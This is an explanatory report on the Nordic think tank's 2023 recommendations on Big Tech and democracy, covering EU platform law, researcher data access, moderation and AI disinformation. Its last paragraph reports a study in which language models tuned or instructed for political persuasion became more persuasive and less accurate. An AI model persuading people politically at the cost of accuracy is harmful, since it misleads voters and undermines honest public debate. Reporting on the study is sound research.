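# The Nordic Think Tank for Tech and Democracy and Its Recommendations

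## Who sat on the think tank and what it was asked to do

The Nordic Think Tank for Tech and Democracy was a temporary group of 13 experts that worked from 2022 to 2023. The Nordic ministers for culture asked it how large online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok affect public debate, and what governments could do about it. The members came from Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, and from the self-governing territories of the Faroe Islands, Greenland and Åland. On 18 April 2023 they published *A Nordic approach to democratic debate in the age of Big Tech*, a report of just under forty pages with eleven recommendations that governments are not obliged to follow.

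### Why ministers for culture took up the subject

The Nordic governments cooperate through the Nordic Council of Ministers. It dates from 1971 and decides by unanimity, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Nordic and Nordic-Baltic cooperation*, and its presidency rotates among the five countries each year. Ministers meet by field in twelve separate councils, including one for culture, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality's *Nordic cultural policy*. The Nordic Council is a separate assembly of parliamentarians who advise the ministers and check that governments carry out what they have agreed. Neither body can make laws, according to nordics.info's *Nordic Council and Nordic Council of Ministers*, so any advice that calls for legislation has to go to national parliaments or the EU.

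The culture ministers took up the subject in Copenhagen on 3 November 2021. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *New initiative* (2021), they did so because democratic conversation was increasingly taking place online and heavier use of digital platforms during the pandemic had drawn attention to who owned them. The problems they listed went well beyond a culture ministry's usual business and included taxation, copyright, personal data and young people's mental health. Antti Kurvinen, the Finnish minister who chaired the culture council that year, argued that a joint effort would be a quicker way to pool what eight countries and territories had each learned.

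They set aside DKK 1 million, about €134,000, and began with the news media. The first part of the money went to a study by Nordicom, a media research centre at the University of Gothenburg. Jonsson Lindell (2021), in *Nordicom to examine technology giants' influence over Nordic news media*, described the commission as a report on private news media that would draw on interviews with people in the industry, statistics and existing research. The study appeared in October 2022. Its main finding, according to Nordicom's *Global platforms are strengthening their grip on the Nordic media markets* (2022), was that a clear majority of digital advertising money in the region now went to global platform companies rather than domestic media. The think tank was the other part of the effort. It had a wider brief and did not have to produce new research.

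### How the group worked

In 2021, the ministers decided to set up a think tank, and they appointed its members in May 2022. They asked the group to discuss the growing influence of social media and Big Tech on democratic debate and to recommend possible political action. The think tank interpreted "Big Tech" fairly narrowly, concentrating on social media that EU law classes as very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Smaller services fell outside that focus, even if they were popular in Iceland or Denmark.

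The Danish Ministry of Culture led the work and provided two of its officials as the secretariat. Ane Halsboe-Jørgensen, the Danish culture minister at the time, hoped for more knowledge of how, and how far, algorithms affect democracy. The official announcement, which Donestech reposted as *New Nordic think tank examines influence of tech giants*, contains her remarks and a promise of a start-up event where outsiders could give their views. The Nordic Council of Ministers for Culture paid for the work, as Jakob Engel-Schmidt (2023), a later Danish culture minister, told parliament.

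The group met in person three times, all in Copenhagen, between September 2022 and February 2023. This gave the members enough time to agree on proposals but little time to investigate how an algorithm works. They relied on published research, some of it their own.

| Member | Country or territory | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Tobias Bornakke (chair) | Denmark | Researcher, co-founder of the analysis firm Analyse & Tal |
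| Anja Bechmann | Denmark | Professor of media studies, Aarhus University |
| Bente Kalsnes | Norway | Professor of communication, Kristiania University College |
| Sumaya Jirde Ali | Norway | Poet, former magazine editor |
| Carl Heath | Sweden | Senior researcher, research institute RISE |
| Martin Holmberg | Sweden | Programme manager for media and democracy, former journalist |
| Minna Aslama Horowitz | Finland | Senior researcher, University of Helsinki |
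| Hanna Haaslahti | Finland | Media artist and director |
| Elfa Ýr Gylfadóttir | Iceland | Director of the Icelandic Media Commission |
| Thorgeir Ólafsson | Iceland | Senior adviser at the public broadcaster RÚV |
| Jákup Brúsá | Faroe Islands | Digital marketing consultant |
| Signe Ravn-Højgaard | Greenland | Assistant professor, University of Greenland |
| Fredrik Granlund | Åland | Journalist at the public broadcaster |

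In the report's *Preface*, Bornakke describes a group drawn from research, media and art, and the table shows the same mix. At least five members worked in media and communication research. Granlund and Holmberg came from journalism, and Haaslahti and Ali from the arts. The biographies mention no practising lawyer, no machine-learning researcher and no engineer who has built a large platform's ranking or moderation systems. Gylfadóttir, as head of a media authority, was the member closest to regulation. Bechmann runs a data laboratory, and Haaslahti works with computer vision as an artist.

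The shortage of legal expertise shows in places. For instance, the members suggest that a new Nordic centre might challenge the platforms' yearly risk assessments "in the role of a 'trusted flagger'". Under EU law, a trusted flagger is an organisation whose notices of illegal content platforms must handle with priority. A lawyer would probably have noticed that this status gives no special standing to dispute a risk assessment.

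A second Danish initiative, an expert group appointed by the government, published an interim report in July 2023, the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Democratic control over big tech business models* (2023). Two of the group's eleven members came from the Technical University of Denmark. The group named the functions it wanted switched off by default, including autoplay, notifications and algorithmic feeds, whereas the Nordic group had asked for settings that give citizens "more control". This difference may be due as much to the Danish group's brief, which was the companies' business model, as to its membership.

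Before the work began, all 13 members disclosed any financial ties to Big Tech companies. The think tank's report notes this but does not print the disclosures, which did not cover members' other professional interests. Granlund and Ólafsson worked for public broadcasters, and the group recommended a stronger mandate for public broadcasters. Bechmann and Horowitz belonged to NORDIS, an EU-funded network of Nordic fact-checkers and researchers, and the group recommended more support for fact-checkers and better data access for researchers. Horowitz and Tveen (2023), in *Report on reflecting the NORDIS research fact checking and literacy activities*, say that the network's work partly informed the recommendations. None of this is improper, and people who know a field tend to see what it lacks, but a finance ministry reading the recommendations would want to know about these affiliations.

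### The diagnosis and the eleven recommendations

The members argue that platforms try to hold each user's attention for as long as possible because they are free to use and earn their income from advertising. Posts that stir up anger hold attention well, so false and divisive material can spread faster than moderate and factual material, and some people, particularly women and the young, withdraw from debates they find hateful. Content moderation, the work of finding and removing illegal or rule-breaking posts, relies heavily on automated tools that companies develop mainly for English. In Danish or Icelandic, those tools may miss harmful posts and delete harmless ones because they easily misclassify satire and historical references. Outsiders cannot check how bad this is because the companies disclose little about their algorithms or moderation, and much of what the public knows comes from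 leaks by former employees.

That last point is part of the diagnosis but also weakens it. For its claim about small languages, the think tank cites a Norwegian government commission on free speech, on which Kalsnes had sat, and an opinion article in a Danish newspaper. The members say only that weaker moderation "may" raise the share of harmful content, and several of their recommendations are in effect requests for the data that would settle the question.

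Each recommendation has a code, and the number in it refers to one of five "visions": a united region, digitally literate citizens, a diversity of platforms, informed public debate, and oversight of Big Tech.

| Code | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1A | Set up a Nordic Centre for Tech and Democracy to support enforcement of EU tech law and develop new policy |
| 2A | Protect children and young people online, and give all citizens more control over their use of platforms |
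| 2B | Create an online hub for sharing knowledge on digital literacy |
| 3A | Support the volunteers who run online communities |
| 3B | Promote technology for open public debate, as an alternative to the large platforms |
| 4A | Give public service media a strong digital mandate |
| 4B | Increase support for independent fact-checkers |
| 4C | Push for better content moderation in the Nordic countries |
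| 4D | Start a Nordic task force on disinformation generated by AI |
| 5A | Support independent researchers' access to platform data and algorithms |
| 5B | Commission a report every two years on the state of Nordic digital democracy |

The eleven headings contain 21 separate requests, four of them under 2A. In some, the members ask the governments to create bodies they could fund themselves: a centre, a literacy hub, an office to help researchers obtain data, and two temporary task forces, one on AI and one on wellbeing. In others, they ask the governments to "push" for things that only the EU or the companies can deliver, such as moderators who know the Nordic languages or a legal duty to verify users' ages. The members gave no cost estimates or deadlines. They addressed most of the requests to "the Nordic countries" without specifying which ministry should act; only 5B names the culture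 ministers.

### Where EU law stood in April 2023

Two EU laws form the background to nearly all of this. One, the Digital Services Act (DSA), sets the duties of online platforms, with the heaviest duties for the largest. Among other things, very large platforms must assess every year the risks they pose to society, including to democracy and users' wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. By April 2023 the EU had adopted the DSA, but platforms had not yet completed the first of these assessments. Horowitz and Tveen later wrote that one of the group's key goals was to consider the new law and extend its measures for Nordic conditions.

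The AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, was still a proposal under negotiation, and the think tank expected it to enter into force in 2025 or 2026. The members expected it to require that users be told when a "deepfake", meaning convincing synthetic or altered media, comes from AI. They doubted this would be enough, since people who spread disinformation with hostile intent are unlikely to label it.

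The group was advising governments on how to use one law that had barely taken effect and another that did not yet exist. Its warnings in April 2023 were therefore predictions, for example that platforms would use bureaucracy to obstruct researchers' requests for data.

### Reception in spring 2023

Engel-Schmidt spoke at the launch in Copenhagen. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Think-tank* (2023) reports that he fully supported the proposals on children and young people and tighter international rules for the tech companies. Karen Ellemann, the Secretary General of the Nordic Council of Ministers, said she would present the recommendations to the culture ministers at their May meeting and hoped to start discussions between the governments.

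On 24 April Engel-Schmidt sent the report to the Danish parliament's committee on digitalisation and IT, with a letter almost identical to the one he addressed to the culture committee that day (Engel-Schmidt, 2023). He wrote that he very much agreed that the tech giants needed stronger democratic control, especially where public debate and children were concerned, and that he looked forward to discussing it with the parties' culture spokespeople. He did not commit to any of the eleven recommendations.

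Bornakke appeared before the digitalisation committee on 10 May. His slides, *Nordisk tænketank for Tech og Demokrati* (2023), make the case for acting as a region: alone, each country is often too small and its politics too opportunistic, while the EU is too large and therefore slow. Twenty-eight million people with a shared democratic tradition might be about the right size. He presented four of the eleven recommendations, those on the centre (1A), children (2A), AI disinformation (4D) and data access (5A), and closed with three proposals for follow-up:

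1. Follow the implementation of the DSA in 2024, make sure that solid procedures exist for bringing Danish problems before the European Commission, and support independent researchers' access to data and algorithms.
2. Keep a close watch on the threat from AI-supported disinformation.
3. Keep up the legislative pressure for stricter regulation of children's and young people's use of social media.

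These requests are smaller than the report's recommendations. Denmark could do all three without its neighbours, and none includes a Nordic centre or a task force. Bornakke was speaking to a national committee, which could not have set up a Nordic institution, so he may have asked only for what it had the power to do.

Six weeks later he sounded much more confident. In an online keynote on 21 June to EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, he said that the ministers had already announced they would implement five of the recommendations, with around 6 million euros. That would be about 45 times the sum they had set aside in 2021. The only source for the figure is his statement in a live transcript, *Tobias Bornakke* (2023), which garbles several other sentences. That autumn the culture ministers made a firmer commitment, agreeing to co-finance a two-year working group on children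 and young people. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic ministers for culture* presents the group as in line with the think tank's advice.

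## Making platforms follow EU law in the Nordic countries

The DSA gives outsiders several ways to check on the largest platforms, but these achieve little unless someone in the region has the time and skill to use them. Four of the think tank's eleven recommendations address this problem. It proposed a Nordic centre to scrutinise the companies' risk assessments (1A), joint pressure for better moderation in Nordic languages (4C), an office to help researchers obtain platform data (5A) and a report every two years on the state of Nordic digital democracy (5B). The DSA does not apply in the whole region, which is a difficulty for all four proposals.

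### Where the law applies and who enforces it

The European Commission decides which platforms count as very large and enforces the heaviest duties against them, while national authorities supervise the smaller ones, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). A very large platform that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for the DSA. The coordinator in the country where a company has its EU base has the most authority over it, and for many big platforms that country is Ireland. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, held this role for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). A Danish or Finnish authority therefore has little direct power over the platforms that Danes and Finns use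 most. It can pass on complaints and has a seat on the European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission.

The size threshold also puts small countries at a disadvantage. A platform counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only about 22 million of the region's 28 million inhabitants live in EU countries (Denmark, Finland and Sweden), so even a service that all of them used would fall well short without users elsewhere. Whether a platform gets the heaviest duties therefore depends on its popularity in countries such as Germany and France, however much it matters in Sweden.

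Reddit, for example, passed the threshold only in August 2026, together with the gaming platform Roblox, according to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK's *Strengere EU-regler for ChatGPT, Reddit og Roblox* (2026). Until then, Reddit did not have to produce a yearly risk assessment, so a Nordic centre would have had none to examine. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine at the same time, because the DSA has no category for large AI services, as Bruns notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

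| Country or territory | Relation to the EU | Status of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland (with Åland), Sweden | Members | Applies |
| Norway, Iceland | Outside the EU, but adopt much of its market law through the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement | Not yet part of the agreement in August 2026 |
| Faroe Islands, Greenland | Parts of the Danish realm, outside both the EU and the EEA | Does not apply |

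In Norway the difficulty is sovereignty. The DSA gives the Commission enforcement powers over private companies. Karianne Tung, the digitalisation minister, calls this entirely new for the EEA, according to the technology site Digi.no's *Håndheving av aldersgrense i sosiale medier gir regjeringen hodepine* (2026). The Centre Party objects to handing over that control. Tung said the government was working as fast as it could, in contact with Iceland and Liechtenstein, but she could not say when the negotiations would end.

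In the meantime, Norway relies on voluntary promises. All the major platforms except X have signed up to a European industry standard against disinformation, and since 2023 the Norwegian Media Authority has reviewed their reports on how they follow it. The Norwegian Ministry of Culture and Equality's *Big Tech and democracy* says the authority finds that most do better than before, but that the quality of reporting varies widely, including on researchers' access to data.

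The think tank wanted its proposed centre to track compliance with the DSA "in the Nordic region". The law covered only half of the region's eight countries and territories in 2023, and still did in August 2026.

### A centre to challenge the platforms' risk assessments

Under recommendation 1A, the Nordic governments would set up a Nordic Centre for Tech and Democracy as part of their cooperation in the Nordic Council of Ministers. The Centre would organise a stronger Nordic voice on tech regulation, partly to offset the industry's growing lobbying, and tell the relevant authorities about problems found by researchers and civil society. It would also appoint an expert panel to examine the platforms' risk assessments each year, publish objections and raise them with the Commission. A board of researchers, legal experts and NGOs would run the Centre independently of the tech sector and the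 Nordic political systems.

That independence would help with the scrutiny but hinder the lobbying. A body that does not answer to the governments cannot negotiate for them, and officials in Brussels would probably treat it as one more interest group. Norway and Iceland have no vote on EU legislation, so at most three governments with votes would back a "Nordic voice" there.

The scrutiny is the more promising half, because the DSA produces a lot of material to examine. The yearly assessments have to cover risks that come from the design, functioning or use of a service. Peers lists the main categories, including illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. The companies must then pay for an independent audit. Article 34 of the DSA also requires them to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those specific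 to one member state, so an assessment that leaves out how a service works in Danish or Finnish is incomplete.

A company sends its assessment to the regulators first and need not publish it until three months after it receives the audit report. It may also remove confidential information before publication. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and warn that they do not show whether companies keep users safe. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has put the reports in a public library that researchers can search with an AI assistant. This makes a Nordic panel's job much easier than it looked in 2023. However, the search matches exact words and can miss passages that use other terms.

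Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, after rejecting the platform's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification. Pornhub had also refused the year before, so a bad audit evidently does not force a change by itself.

The "trusted flagger" status that the members had in mind would not give the Centre more power. Under Article 22 of the DSA, a national coordinator can award the status to an organisation that is expert at finding illegal content, independent of the platforms, and accurate in its work. Platforms must then give priority to the organisation's notices, but only those about particular pieces of illegal content, so the status would not help the Centre challenge a weak risk assessment. It also would not cover much of what worried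 the think tank, including divisive posts and many false claims, because that content is legal. If the Centre reported such content anyway, it might lose the status, since coordinators can suspend flaggers that send too many imprecise or poorly supported notices.

The Centre would not need the status anyway. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Anyone could have looked for this by comparing the reports. The Commission drew on published outside evidence and on complaints received from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. A Nordic centre could likewise publish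 its own analysis or, under Article 53, complain to a national coordinator on behalf of users.

A month earlier the Commission had reached a similar preliminary conclusion about TikTok. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the Commission faulted the company for inadequately assessing how its feed can lead users through one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. The members wanted their panel to raise objections close to this one. The process is also slow. The Commission opened the Meta proceedings in April 2024, and more than two and a half years later Meta could still reply before any final decision.

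No Nordic centre of this kind appears to have opened by December 2026. Denmark has a centre for social media, tech and democracy, but it is a national body and cannot represent the region.

### Moderation in Nordic languages

In recommendation 4C, the members wanted the Nordic countries to push jointly for high-quality moderation, both in the EU and in talks with the companies. They suggested urging the companies to employ moderators who know the Nordic cultures. They also wanted platforms to be required to disclose how people and algorithms moderate content, "categorised by language and cultural background", including what they delete or downgrade and who decides.

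The DSA already required part of this. Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months how many people they assign to moderation in each official language of the member states, those people's qualifications, and how accurate the automated tools are in each language. Platforms must also send the Commission their reasons for removing or restricting content for inclusion in a public database. The members knew about the six-monthly reports and called for "greater insight", but they did not say which figures were missing.

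The biggest gap is probably the lack of figures on moderators who read Norwegian and Icelandic. Neither is an official language of an EU member state, so a platform can comply with Article 42 without saying whether it employs any. The same goes for Faroese and Greenlandic. A joint Nordic demand for these figures would have been easy to make, and compliance would have been easy to check. It would also have helped the places that the DSA leaves out.

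Sorting moderation data by "cultural background" would be much harder than sorting it by language. A platform can usually detect a post's language, but it would have to guess the user's background, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. Staff numbers show whether a platform has anyone to read Finnish posts, but not whether that person can recognise Finnish satire. The accuracy figures relate more directly to the members' concerns, although they depend on how each company defines an error.

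The Commission has made some progress on users' rights to complain. On 30 November 2026, it made commitments from Meta legally binding, giving the company four months to introduce easier ways to report illegal content and contest moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. These changes should help Danish and Swedish users as much as anyone in the EU, but an easier complaint process does little for a Danish user if nobody who reads Danish handles the complaint.

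Platforms must consider linguistic aspects in their risk assessments, so the Nordic coordinators can ask the Commission to look into an assessment that leaves out their languages. This gives them a stronger argument than appealing to the companies' goodwill. To make that request, they would need evidence of how well moderation works in each language, and most of it is in data that only the platforms hold.

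### An office to help researchers get platform data

The members expected researchers to struggle to use their new rights. In recommendation 5A, they asked that no independent researcher working for the public good be shut out, and that platforms' terms of service not stop researchers who follow the rules from web scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). They also wanted a permanent Nordic office to guide researchers through applications and data protection rules, and to track which requests had succeeded elsewhere in Europe. The office should also work towards data storage outside Big Tech, for example through the Nordic statistical agencies.

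Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers the right to access data from very large platforms by two routes. They can ask a platform directly for public data. For non-public data, they need a coordinator's approval as "vetted researchers". The second route could not open until the Commission adopted a delegated act, a set of detailed rules, in July 2025. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, according to RWTH Aachen's *Online Access Begins* (2026).

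Suppose that a media researcher in Aarhus wants to know whether TikTok handles reported hate speech worse in Danish than in English, which is what the think tank suspected but could not show. Her request would go through these steps:

1. **Check whether public data is enough.** The Irish regulator expects applicants to consider this first, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. It is not enough here, because she needs posts that users reported and TikTok deleted.
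2. **Apply.** She can file with the Danish coordinator or the Irish one. The Danish authority can only give an opinion, and the Irish regulator decides because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland.
3. **Meet seven conditions.** She must show that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding, can keep the data secure, asks for no more data than she needs, is studying a systemic risk in the EU, and will publish her results free of charge. The proposed office would help most at this point.
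4. **Wait for a decision.** This can take 80 working days, or about four months.
5. **Let the regulator approach TikTok.** If it approves her, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* states that the company accepts no direct applications for it.
6. **Settle the terms.** TikTok can ask for changes to the request, and mediation may follow. After that come the agreements and access itself, which the regulator can withdraw at any time, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the process.

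Applications for platform data can easily fail. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. In February 2026 the Irish regulator turned them down on five of the seven conditions. It found that they had not proved they qualified as researchers, although they worked full time at universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages.

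The researchers were well prepared. Two of them had taken part in a European pilot on how Article 40 should work, and their security plans followed standards that had won them research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that Article 40 is a legal procedure in which the university is the real applicant, with its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer involved from the start. Few researchers have ready access to all of these people. A Nordic office could have caught the language mistake quickly. Over time it would also learn what the Irish regulator expects, which no single university will learn from one application every few years.

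The office could do little about the rest, since it would have no say in the decision and could not shorten the queue in Dublin. The shared data store might help with the security condition, but the Nordic statistical agencies would also have to satisfy the Irish regulator. This is because the coordinator determines the technical, legal and organisational arrangements for access, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. A colleague in Oslo would have further problems, because Norway has no coordinator within the EU system yet and a study of Norwegian debate alone would probably not count as research on a risk in the EU.

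Others have since taken over some of the office's proposed work. The portal is supposed to display successful applications, and the national coordinators are writing joint guidance for applicants. They had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Around the same time, Matheson was still waiting for the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request. With so few cases, each matters as a precedent, so legal help in preparing them is more valuable than another guide.

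The think tank had predicted that platforms would use bureaucracy to keep researchers out. For non-public data, the first obstacle was instead the regulator's own standard of proof, much of which Goanta and Iamnitchi accept as reasonable because the data is so sensitive. For public data, the prediction was accurate. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen (2025), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches. X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public information independently, for example by scraping, and the other two breaches concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive.

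The decision gave legal backing to what the members had asked for on scraping, at least for public data on X. X had 90 working days to fix its data access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission has also accepted commitments from the marketplace AliExpress. It reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had also made it hard for researchers to get public data, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports. None of this required a Nordic office, and it benefits Danish researchers as much as Dutch ones.

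### A report every two years

In recommendation 5B, the think tank asked the culture ministers to commission a report on, among other things, how very large platforms moderate content in the region. The report would include a Nordic Tech-Democracy Index, inspired by the Reuters Institute's yearly *Digital News Report*, to track changes over time. The members suggested measuring online political and civic participation, trust, and the spread of hate speech and false information across platforms and countries.

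These measures need very different data. Surveys can cover participation and trust, and they work as well in Nuuk or Tórshavn as in Stockholm. The *Digital News Report* also uses surveys. Hate speech and false information are harder to measure, because someone has to collect large samples of posts from each platform and classify them consistently in every language, including small ones for which automated tools are poor. Bornakke had led several studies of social media debate across the Nordic countries, so the members had reason to think this was possible, and the analysis firm he co-founded would have been an obvious candidate for the work.

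Article 40 is an awkward basis for an index because vetted access is for a specific project with a justified time frame, while an index needs the same data repeatedly for years. Public data would suit an index better if platforms stopped obstructing access to it. Even then, recorded hate speech in Norway might rise only because a platform had opened up more of its data or the classifier had improved. Combining such figures with survey answers in a single score would hide this, and the ministers would learn more from seeing the two series separately.

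The report would still have helped with the other three recommendations. The Centre could have compared a company's own risk assessment with regional evidence, and the coordinators could have shown the Commission evidence about moderation in their languages. The report was also the easiest of the four recommendations to start, since the culture ministers had already paid for one study of the platforms' influence and did not need EU law to commission another. It is unclear whether they commissioned it, or whether the governments set up the data office.

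## Countering AI-generated disinformation and supporting public debate

Stricter supervision of platforms does not stop people from producing false content, and by early 2023 AI had made producing it much cheaper. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and other new tools could generate convincing images, voices and video. The Nordic Think Tank for Tech and Democracy responded by recommending a temporary task force on AI-generated disinformation (4D). Five other recommendations concern how people get information and debate it: they cover public service media (4A), fact-checkers (4B), volunteer-run groups (3A), alternatives to the large platforms (3B) and digital literacy teaching (2B).

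### The case for a task force

The members considered AI disinformation especially dangerous for the Nordic democracies because they depend on trust. Elsewhere in the report, the members credited Nordic citizens with high media literacy and resilience to manipulation, but did not say which effect they expected to be stronger.

The think tank doubted that hostile actors would obey the AI Act's disclosure rules, so it asked the Nordic governments to commission a group of experts in technology, policy and disinformation. The group would look for quick ways to limit the damage from AI-generated disinformation and for long-term measures to supplement the Act. It would report to the governments and the tech companies, and the Nordic countries would then promote the best ideas in the EU.

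The experts were to work "in collaboration with relevant Big Tech companies", whereas the proposed Nordic Centre was to be independent of the tech sector. Collaboration has a practical purpose, since the companies can see coordinated posting that is mostly hidden from outsiders. But the members did not say what the companies would have to share, or whether those companies could influence the findings.

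### What the AI Act requires

The worry about hostile actors fits the European Commission's original proposal of 2021, which put the duty to disclose a deepfake on whoever used the AI system. The final law also binds the companies that make such systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, these "providers" must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect, and make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious.

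People and organisations that use AI professionally ("deployers") must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. For satire and art, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough.

The article has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. It is therefore too early to tell how well the marks work. National authorities handle most enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

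How much this helps depends on who makes the fake. Suppose that a false recording of a Danish party leader appears a week before an election:

| Who made it | Must they label it? | Does it carry a hidden mark? |
|---|---|---|
| An advertising agency using a commercial AI tool | Yes | Yes, if the provider complies |
| A private person using the same tool for fun | No, personal use is exempt | Yes, if the provider complies |
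| A foreign influence operation running its own copy of an AI model | On paper, but it will hardly comply | Probably not, since it can leave the mark out |

The think tank's members foresaw foreign disinformation operations but not deepfakes made by private individuals. A fake recording that a political supporter makes as a joke can mislead as many voters as one made by a foreign intelligence service, but the AI Act does not require private individuals who generate deepfakes and share them on social media to disclose anything.

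The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) explains how to meet these duties. Bechmann, one of the think tank's Danish members, chaired the working group on the part for deployers. The part for providers prescribes two layers of marking for most content: a digitally signed statement in the file's metadata, which a screenshot does not preserve, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove.

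Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that the watermark is less reliable in shorter texts, and they require it only above 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 150 English words. Most comments in a Facebook thread are shorter than that, so the code does little about fake commenters.

Companies that sign the code must also offer a way to check content for their marks (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). By 18 November 2026, the code had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was not on the list. The law still applies to ByteDance, but the company must show in another way that it complies.

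The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing these duties. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those without reasonable safeguards against it. Such images can drive women out of public debate, and labelling them would do little to help the victims.

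The members overlooked Article 35 of the DSA, which lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms may take to reduce systemic risks. A platform can mark a deepfake regardless of who made it, if it can recognise it. The task force could have started by asking how well the platforms recognise and mark deepfakes in the Nordic countries.

### From the prime ministers' proposals to New Nordics AI

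The idea of a task force soon reached the Nordic prime ministers. On 31 October 2023 in Oslo, they gave three tasks to the ministers for Nordic co-operation, who coordinate the governments' joint work. The ministers were to strengthen cooperation on tracking AI disinformation, seek ways to secure researchers' access to platform data, and explore how to protect democracy from AI threats, including in small communities at special risk (Nordic Prime Ministers, *Nordic digital resilience*, 2023). The prime ministers called this work a continuation of the think tank's recommendations.

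They weakened 4D by asking the ministers only to "explore" setting up a task force and by limiting its purpose to tracking the use of AI in disinformation, whereas the think tank had wanted countermeasures. It is unclear whether the ministers set one up.

A Nordic-Baltic centre for AI, New Nordics AI, opened on 22 October 2025, but it has a different purpose. One of its first tasks is to run a network for developers of language models. The culture ministers agreed to fund the network a week later because they were concerned that AI models would marginalise or misrepresent small languages, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic ministers for culture invest in joint network for AI language models* (2025). Better models for Danish or Icelandic could help moderators and fact-checkers find false posts, but they could also help people write them.

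### Does disinformation divide people?

The members wrote that false information "may fuel polarisation" and cited three works in support, two of which fit the claim badly. *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter* (Osmundsen et al., 2021) combined survey answers from more than 2,300 American Twitter users with records of what they had shared. People who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share false political news. This suggests that polarisation leads people to spread false stories, which is the reverse of what the members claimed. Bechmann co-authored the paper, so the group had ready access to this finding.

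In *Misinformation on Misinformation*, Altay, Berriche and Acerbi (2023) argue against alarm about misinformation. They say that most online content is entertainment rather than news, that clicks and shares are poor evidence of belief, and that false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them. They also dispute the claim that falsehoods spread faster than the truth, because the result depends on how researchers define both.

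One of the think tank's sources, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people had shared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, mainly because of human users rather than bots. However, the sample contained only stories that fact-checkers had examined, which are not typical of news in general. The study measured how far stories spread, not whether they changed anyone's opinion.

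Nordic evidence is limited but suggests caution. Horowitz and Tveen summarise an Uppsala University study of conversations about immigration on a large Swedish forum. Conversations with links to alternative media were more negative about immigration, but also shorter, and they ended sooner. The same users shared both alternative and mainstream links, and the conversations differed little overall, so it is doubtful that the links themselves had much effect.

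Conversational AI has since added a form of influence that these studies could not cover. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Tailoring arguments to each person had much less effect, although the think tank had named targeting individuals as one of the main threats.

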